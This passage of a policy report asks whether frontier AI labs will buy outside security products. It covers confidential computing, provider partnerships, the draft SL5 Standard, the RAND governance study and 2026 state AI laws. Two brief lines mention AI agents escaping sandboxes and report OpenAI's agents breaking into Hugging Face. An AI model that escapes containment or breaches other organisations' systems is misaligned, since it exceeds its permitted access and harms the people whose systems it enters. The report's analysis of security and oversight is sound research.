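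Anthropic does not appear to have announced a finished version. It described the work as early and said it was "too soon to forecast" which designs or features would follow. Irregular presented the paper as research, and a year later *OpenPcc* (2026) still described Anthropic's work as a high-level design. Anthropic may already use parts of the design internally. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such services by mid-2027.

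Other developers have gone further. Cohere, a smaller model developer, offers a service called Model Vault Encrypted and has Intel check the attestation, according to its *Confidential Computing Primer*. Cohere's *Security Model* acknowledges remaining risks, including attacks on the hardware and an operator stopping the service. SpaceXAI's work with Dell is the closest example from a frontier lab, but it protects models at customers' sites and doesn't show whether SpaceXAI protects its own training clusters in the same way. In a survey by IDC and an industry consortium, reported by VentureBeat, 57% of organisations were testing confidential computing and 18% used it in production.

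### Selling to, partnering with or being copied by a provider

The main attraction for a small firm is that one integration can reach several labs. In the earlier monitor example, fitting the product to one lab's systems cost $3 million a year. Suppose fitting it to a cloud costs $5 million a year, plus $500,000 for each lab that uses it there.

| Route to five labs | Yearly cost of fitting the product |
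|---|---|
| Directly to each lab | $15 million |
| Through one cloud that all five use | $7.5 million |
| Through two clouds | $12.5 million |
| Through three clouds | $17.5 million |

Going through providers saves a firm money only if its lab customers share a provider. A firm with two lab customers on the same cloud would pay $6 million either way, and a firm with only one would do better to deal with the lab directly.

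A small firm could sell its product to a neocloud, but NVIDIA may be reducing the neoclouds' need to buy. On 21 October 2026, NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal, which lets frontier labs run sensitive work on dedicated servers that other companies own, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). The lab operates and verifies the servers itself, so it relies less on the neocloud's security software. The lab may still need help with attestation and keys.

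Several firms already partner with NVIDIA. Fortanix (2025) offers combined attestation and key release on NVIDIA's chips, though its announcement is aimed at hospitals, banks and governments. *NVIDIA Releases Zero-Trust AI Factory Reference Architecture* (2026) lists Fortanix, Anjuna Security, Red Hat and Intel among the partners in a published design for protecting models on rented or shared machines. Tinfoil says it has worked with Meta on running Llama confidentially. That work is the clearest sign that a small firm in this field can reach a frontier lab, but Tinfoil does not say whether Meta adopted any of its software.

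Approval may be slow because a provider will want to test any product it endorses. NVIDIA tells customers to keep to the configurations it supports, so the security vendor's product has to work with those. If approval took 18 months and the vendor spent $10 million a year, it would need $15 million before its first sale, and a new generation of chips might arrive in the meantime.

Providers can also copy a partner's product and include it in their own service. Google Cloud publishes its own software for sending encrypted prompts to an attested server, and NVIDIA runs its own attestation service. NVIDIA also announced tools for assessing risks in AI models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington*.

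At the same event, NVIDIA announced a model called Nemotron 4 Super and claimed "frontier accuracy" for it. NVIDIA therefore competes to some extent with the labs that buy its chips, as Google does with the labs that use its cloud. Confidential computing helps because it lets a lab rent a rival's servers without revealing its weights to the rival.

A small firm probably has its best chance with work that a provider can't credibly do for itself. If a lab wants protection from its cloud provider, the provider should not hold the keys. Anthropic was exploring arrangements in which other parties would check the trusted code and run independent keyservers. An outside firm could do both without seeing the weights, and could offer the same service on several clouds.

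An independent keyserver would still have to trust the chip maker. If attackers learned to forge NVIDIA's signed reports, every keyserver that relied on them could release weights to the wrong machine, so several labs might lose their weights at once. NVIDIA also has a financial stake in many neoclouds. Dina (2026), in *Huang*, cites a report that it has put more than $170 billion at risk for them, and NDTV Profit describes agreements in which NVIDIA guarantees a neocloud a minimum revenue. The same company may therefore make the chips, verify them and profit when a lab rents them. A lab could reduce this dependence by using chips from several makers, but the outside firm would then have to support each maker's chips.

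### What would show that the route works

The clearest evidence would be a frontier lab that relied on an outside firm's software to release its production weights at two or more providers. The lab would need to publish the share of its weight-holding servers that the software covered, how much speed those servers lost, and how often the keyserver refused a legitimate server. If the lab started 5,000 servers a day and the keyserver wrongly refused 0.1% of them, staff would have five failures to investigate every day.

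Independent testers would also have to attack the system with a provider administrator's privileges. They could alter the loader, replay an old report and try to read the server's memory from the hypervisor. A separate team with access to the building could test the physical protection, which commercial chip makers do not promise.

The firm could test whether one integration serves several labs by recording the hours its engineers spend on each lab. If the first lab on a cloud took 2,000 hours and the second took 300, most of the work would carry over. If the second took 1,800, the firm would be doing custom work for each lab and would gain little by going through the provider.

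## Standards, audits and government requirements

A lab with no commercial reason to buy outside security work may still do so if a rule requires it, a possibility Mawby and Landes raised in their case for safety products. But as of December 2026, none of the main AI laws in the US or the EU required a lab to buy a security product. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire independent auditors from 2028, but auditors check a lab's controls rather than supply them.

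### Who gets the money

Different kinds of requirements send money to different people. A rule can require a control, such as encryption between data centres, and let the lab decide how to provide it, or it can require an independent assessor. A government can also refuse to buy from companies that don't meet a standard.

| What the government requires | Who is likely to get paid | Why a product firm may get nothing |
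|---|---|---|
| A control | The lab's own engineers or a product firm | The lab can build the control itself |
| An independent assessor | An auditor or testing firm | The assessor examines controls the lab already has |
| A standard for government suppliers | The lab's engineers and an assessor, and sometimes a product firm | The lab can build the controls or give up government business |

Regulation helps a supplier only if it creates demand for the kind of product that supplier sells. An audit requirement, for example, could increase demand for evaluation services without increasing demand for sandboxes.

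### The SL5 Standard

The draft SL5 Standard of March 2026 shows how a detailed rule might affect purchases. It describes protection against attackers with about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as a set of additions and changes (an "overlay") to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. For each control, they reprint NIST's text, fill in some of the choices NIST leaves open and add guidance for AI labs, so a lab that already follows the catalogue can see what it would have to change.

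The draft has 43 controls in 10 families, according to the website that Thiergart and colleagues updated in June. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings, new chips and staff vetting, so a lab that wants to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 would have to start on them now. The lab would take most of its other controls from existing government standards for sensitive systems.

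The SL5 draft would create demand for some products and shut out others. A lab would do its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. Inside it, the model weights would sit in smaller enclaves that run only tested and signed code, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. A detection product that sends records to its maker's cloud could not work there. A supplier's engineer who came to repair a product would normally need an escort the whole time.

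The draft's acknowledgements name contributors from labs (OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security) and suppliers (two people from Irregular and the head of Tinfoil). According to the draft, they do not necessarily endorse all of it. Their involvement makes the controls more likely to work in a real lab, but some of their companies could also profit from those controls.

### From one requirement to a purchase

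The draft's rule on traffic between a lab's sites is one of the few that would almost force a lab to buy something. It combines two controls, SC-8(1) on encryption and SC-29 on diversity.

1. NIST's encryption control requires an organisation to protect data in transit. The organisation chooses whether to prevent others from reading the data, to detect changes, or both.
2. The SL5 draft chooses both. It requires inline network encryptors, devices that encrypt everything passing between two sites.
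3. Each device must use an encryption module validated to at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard.
4. The diversity control then requires at least two encryptors from different manufacturers, one after the other, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.
5. A lab with two sites needs two devices at each end of the link, or four in all. With three sites linked directly to one another, it needs 12.

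At an assumed $50,000 each, 12 devices would cost $600,000. A lab could make one of the two models itself but would have to get the other from another company. It would probably buy both, because validating its own device would take time and bring little benefit. The sellers would most likely be established makers of encryption equipment, not AI safety startups.

Adding a second manufacturer's encryptors also makes the link less reliable. If each device works 99.9% of the time and failures are independent, a link with two devices is down for about 17.5 hours a year and a link with four for about 35. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether several encryptors in a row can protect a long-distance link against the most capable states. If the encryptors can't, labs may have to carry large amounts of data between sites on encrypted disks.

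Other controls in the draft would send the money elsewhere.

| Control | What the lab must do | Who is likely to get paid |
|---|---|---|
| SA-4, acquisition | Write security features into contracts for AI chips | Chip makers |
| SA-20, custom development | Rewrite critical components if the supply-chain risk is unacceptable | Mainly the lab's own engineers |
| SA-21, developer screening | Vet the people who develop critical components | Vetting firms, or the supplier's own staff |
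| AC-4(15), screening of data | Check all outside data for attacks on AI models | A product firm or researchers, if anyone can make it work |

The last of these could suit a startup, because labs would need something that nobody can yet provide. The draft acknowledges that current methods fail against sophisticated attackers and expects labs to invest in research. But under SA-20, the draft supports labs building their own products when they distrust the ones available.

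### Adoption so far

The SL5 Standard is voluntary, and no lab appears to have announced adopting it. The Institute for Security and Technology lists no adopters on the task force's page, and thinks SL5 will probably not arrive before AI can automate AI research. Labs may have adopted individual controls without saying so, but the participation of their security staff is much weaker evidence of adoption than a budget or a building contract would be.

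Less demanding standards may spread sooner. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) adapts 262 controls from the same NIST catalogue to defend against organised criminals and insiders, and is meant to take six to 12 months to put in place. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes data centres for running finished models at the much stricter SL5. They would use proven technology, including data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. Fixed software and limited connections would make these data centres impractical for most work, so RAND recommends them for national security and emergency services.

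Standards bodies are also writing rules for AI data centres. In June 2026, the European body ETSI published a specification covering isolation between users of shared accelerators, secure logs and the recovery of interrupted training runs, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026). In the US, NIST is preparing overlays for AI systems, but organisations do not have to use them.

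A government could also pay for products before any lab orders them. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to develop the necessary hardware, software, buildings and staff checks. This would help with products too risky for a small company to develop alone, though a lab could still refuse to install them.

### What made rules work in other industries

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares seven regimes for enforcing security rules in other US industries, covering chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear power, health records, payment cards, classified work and defence contractors. It also draws on FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services. Between January and March 2025, the RAND team interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, mainly to learn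 how the government could help labs.

The team found that an effective regime needs a capable overseer, clear requirements, a way to check compliance and a penalty for ignoring the rules. Regimes that neglected one of these had more gaps. But public data was too limited to show which regime produced the best security, and few interviewees were current lab employees. The findings are therefore better evidence of how rules fail than of how much a good rule would improve a lab's security.

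Companies often failed to comply when nobody checked. The US Defense Department at first let contractors declare that they met its security requirements. In 2019 auditors examined a sample of contractors and found that some did not use multifactor authentication. Many contractors now need an independent assessment to win contracts. Health regulators also found failures to comply when they began to audit organisations that had assessed themselves.

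Independent checks can fail too. Companies that handle card payments have to scan their networks for weaknesses, but some approved scanning tools missed known flaws, so companies with serious unresolved weaknesses sometimes received certificates. The rule created a market for outside work, but some of the work was poor. A lab that hired the cheapest auditor the law allowed could also be certified despite serious weaknesses.

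Overseers also need enough staff. The rules on health records cover more than a million organisations, but at one point the regulator had only 60 investigators. A frontier AI regulator would have far fewer companies to watch, so it could examine each one closely, but it would need specialists and would have to compete with the labs to hire them.

Detailed rules are easier to understand and enforce, but one security expert told the RAND team that they can turn security into paperwork, where a company completes a checklist and assumes it is safe. Flexible rules set a goal and let each company choose how to reach it. For example, a university that stores dangerous chemicals can lock one building instead of fencing the whole campus. Someone must then judge whether the chosen measures are good enough, which takes more skill than checking a list.

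Some electricity companies ignored their industry body's voluntary standards until a 2005 law let it impose penalties. The payment card industry did better without a law by writing its own standard and giving companies incentives to follow it. Frontier labs have no comparable body that can exclude a member from the market.

Mitch and colleagues sketch three possible regimes for AI. Under the strictest, government officials would inspect labs and try to break into their systems, so private testers might get little of the work. Private assessors would do more under the other two, a scheme for federal suppliers and an industry-run certificate. A fourth option has no binding rules, and the government would share intelligence and expertise with labs that wanted them. As outlined, none of these options requires labs to buy controls from outside.

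### Governments as customers

Purchasing conditions can change a company's behaviour without a new law. Cloud companies need FedRAMP approval to sell to federal agencies, and face stricter requirements if they handle more sensitive data. The company pays for the controls and the assessment, and can lose its approval if it stops complying.

NIST's draft on AI data centres, by Guo and Tomlinson, could become part of such conditions. It is voluntary, and NIST took comments until 25 September 2026. But Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes that earlier NIST publications, including SP 800-53, became requirements for government contractors. A supplier whose product already met the final version would have an advantage with any lab that wanted federal contracts.

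A lab's incentive to meet government security requirements depends on how much federal contracts are worth to it relative to the cost of compliance. If federal work earned a lab $80 million a year and compliance cost $30 million, the lab would comply. If compliance cost $100 million, it might give up the work or serve the government from a separate, smaller system. It could then use outside products on that system without changing how it protects its research cluster.

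Conditions on government suppliers can also keep small firms out. Mitch and colleagues report that many companies with fewer than 50 employees told US officials and industry groups that the defence rules were a serious barrier. A lab may have to pass the same conditions on to its own suppliers. A startup with a good containment tool could then lose a sale because it could not afford the paperwork.

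Other federal rules restrict whom a data centre can deal with. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) lists government reviews of foreign investment, limits on access to sensitive data, and export controls. Mondaq adds that agencies have banned some foreign-made equipment. These rules may help American suppliers win business from foreign ones, but they can leave labs with fewer products to choose from.

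### The law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Its security section commits them to stating which attackers their protection should stop and to choosing measures that match. The code also expects outside evaluators to test many of these models, with exceptions, such as when a developer cannot find a qualified one. It defines a state-of-the-art framework as one that goes "beyond best practice" (quoted in METR, 2025). A developer can meet the code's security commitments with tools it has written itself.

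California's SB 53, the first state law on frontier AI, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders, and how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Large developers must also disclose whether outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, as ZwillGen explains. But a developer could apparently comply by disclosing that none did.

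The public may learn little about suppliers from these frameworks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that developers may remove details to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity. Either reason could cover the name of a detection product.

New York first passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act, then amended it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) describes the original version as requiring reasonable cybersecurity protections and forbidding the release of models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds the requirements in California, New York and Illinois nearly identical, except that Illinois also requires an audit. New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE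 Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first state law to require an independent annual audit of large AI developers. The audit duty applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements* reports that audits become compulsory a year later, or 90 days after a company passes the revenue threshold.

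Cooley (2026) sees the audit as a move from describing safety practices to showing that they work. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the act, which includes having a framework that covers cybersecurity. But the developer writes the framework, so a developer that commits to little and meets those commitments may pass the audit with weak security. Legislators also added provisions on auditors' qualifications and the protection of proprietary information, so the auditor will face some of the same disputes over secrecy as embedded evaluators.

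The fines are small for a frontier lab. According to Carahsoft, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $3 million fine is 0.6% of the revenue at which audits become mandatory, and less than the $5 million a year that each of the five labs paid for a shared monitor in the earlier example. A bad audit could cost a lab more in lost customers than in fines.

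Two California bills from 2025 dealt with AI assessors. SB 813 proposed independent bodies that could certify developers' safety practices and give certified developers some legal protection. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. Neither bill proposed requiring developers to buy security products. California had no general audit duty for frontier developers by July 2026, when Illinois became the first state to impose one.

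There is no equivalent federal law. At the White House on 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed a voluntary accord that cannot be enforced in court. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

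Federal testers also examine models before release under voluntary agreements. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reported in May that the Commerce Department's testing centre had completed more than 40 assessments. Because the government does this testing itself, the agreements may create little work for private firms.

| Rule | Cybersecurity | Outside assessors | Outside product required? |
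|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Adequate protection for the model and its infrastructure | The code expects outside evaluators, with exceptions | No |
| California SB 53 | Published practices for protecting unreleased weights | Developers must disclose whether they used any | No |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | No |
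| Illinois SB 315 | The framework must cover it | Annual independent audit from 2028 | No |
| White House accord | Internal controls | External auditor, voluntary | None reported |

### Would stricter rules lead labs to buy?

Security rules can become outdated quickly. Federal officials had not updated the cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than ten years, and some plants told reviewers that it no longer applied to them. Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly complains that the state agency that reviews SB 53 each year can report that the law needs changing but cannot change it. A rule that requires today's best sandbox could force labs to keep paying for it after agents have learned to escape it.

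Flexible rules stay current longer because they can adapt more easily. The EU code's standard changes as the technology does, and a voluntary overlay can be revised without waiting for a legislature. But the more freedom a rule gives a lab, the more easily the lab can comply with in-house tools. A supplier would gain most from a precise rule, which is also the kind that becomes outdated fastest. The SL5 draft partly avoids this problem by requiring encryptors from two manufacturers without naming a model, though that works only for equipment that several companies already make.

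Certification can also favour large companies. A $300,000 assessment, for example, would be 15% of revenue for a startup with $2 million in sales, but 0.015% for a company with $2 billion. Illinois exempts small AI developers through a revenue threshold, but this does not help a small supplier whose customer demands a certificate. Public funding for assessments would help, as would letting a startup use one assessment with every lab. In the defence industry, the government offers small firms free advice and training.

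The most serious objection is that labs can usually comply without buying anything except an audit. Illinois gave them almost 18 months from the governor's signature to the first compulsory audits, and RAND expects a lab to reach SL3 in six to 12 months, so a well-staffed lab has time to write many of the controls itself. If an auditor finds that a lab's own monitor doesn't work, the lab may replace it with an outside product, but it may also repair it, which would make the lab safer without helping any supplier.

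A common standard of the kind the Foundation for American Innovation recommends would help labs compare products, but it would also give their own engineers a clear specification to build from. It could therefore increase or reduce purchases from outside vendors.

### Comparing purchases before and after a duty

Illinois will provide the best early test, though not before 2028. Researchers would need data on each covered lab's spending on outside products, auditors and its own security engineers. The data would have to start before the legislature passed the bill in May 2026, to include any purchases labs made in anticipation. The labs could give these figures to a neutral body in confidence, as they could with records of security incidents.

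An increase in purchases alone would not prove that the law worked, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face within a week of the governor's signature, which gave labs a separate reason to spend more. Researchers could compare the same labs' purchases for audited and unaudited controls. If purchases for audited controls rose from four a year to ten, while purchases for unaudited controls rose from four to seven, the law might account for about three of the six extra purchases. With so few labs, a single large contract could still distort the result.

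The kind of spending matters as much as the amount. If a law led a lab to spend an extra $20 million on its own engineers, $2 million on auditors and nothing on outside products, it might improve the lab's security considerably, but a company that had built a containment product in the hope of regulation would gain nothing.
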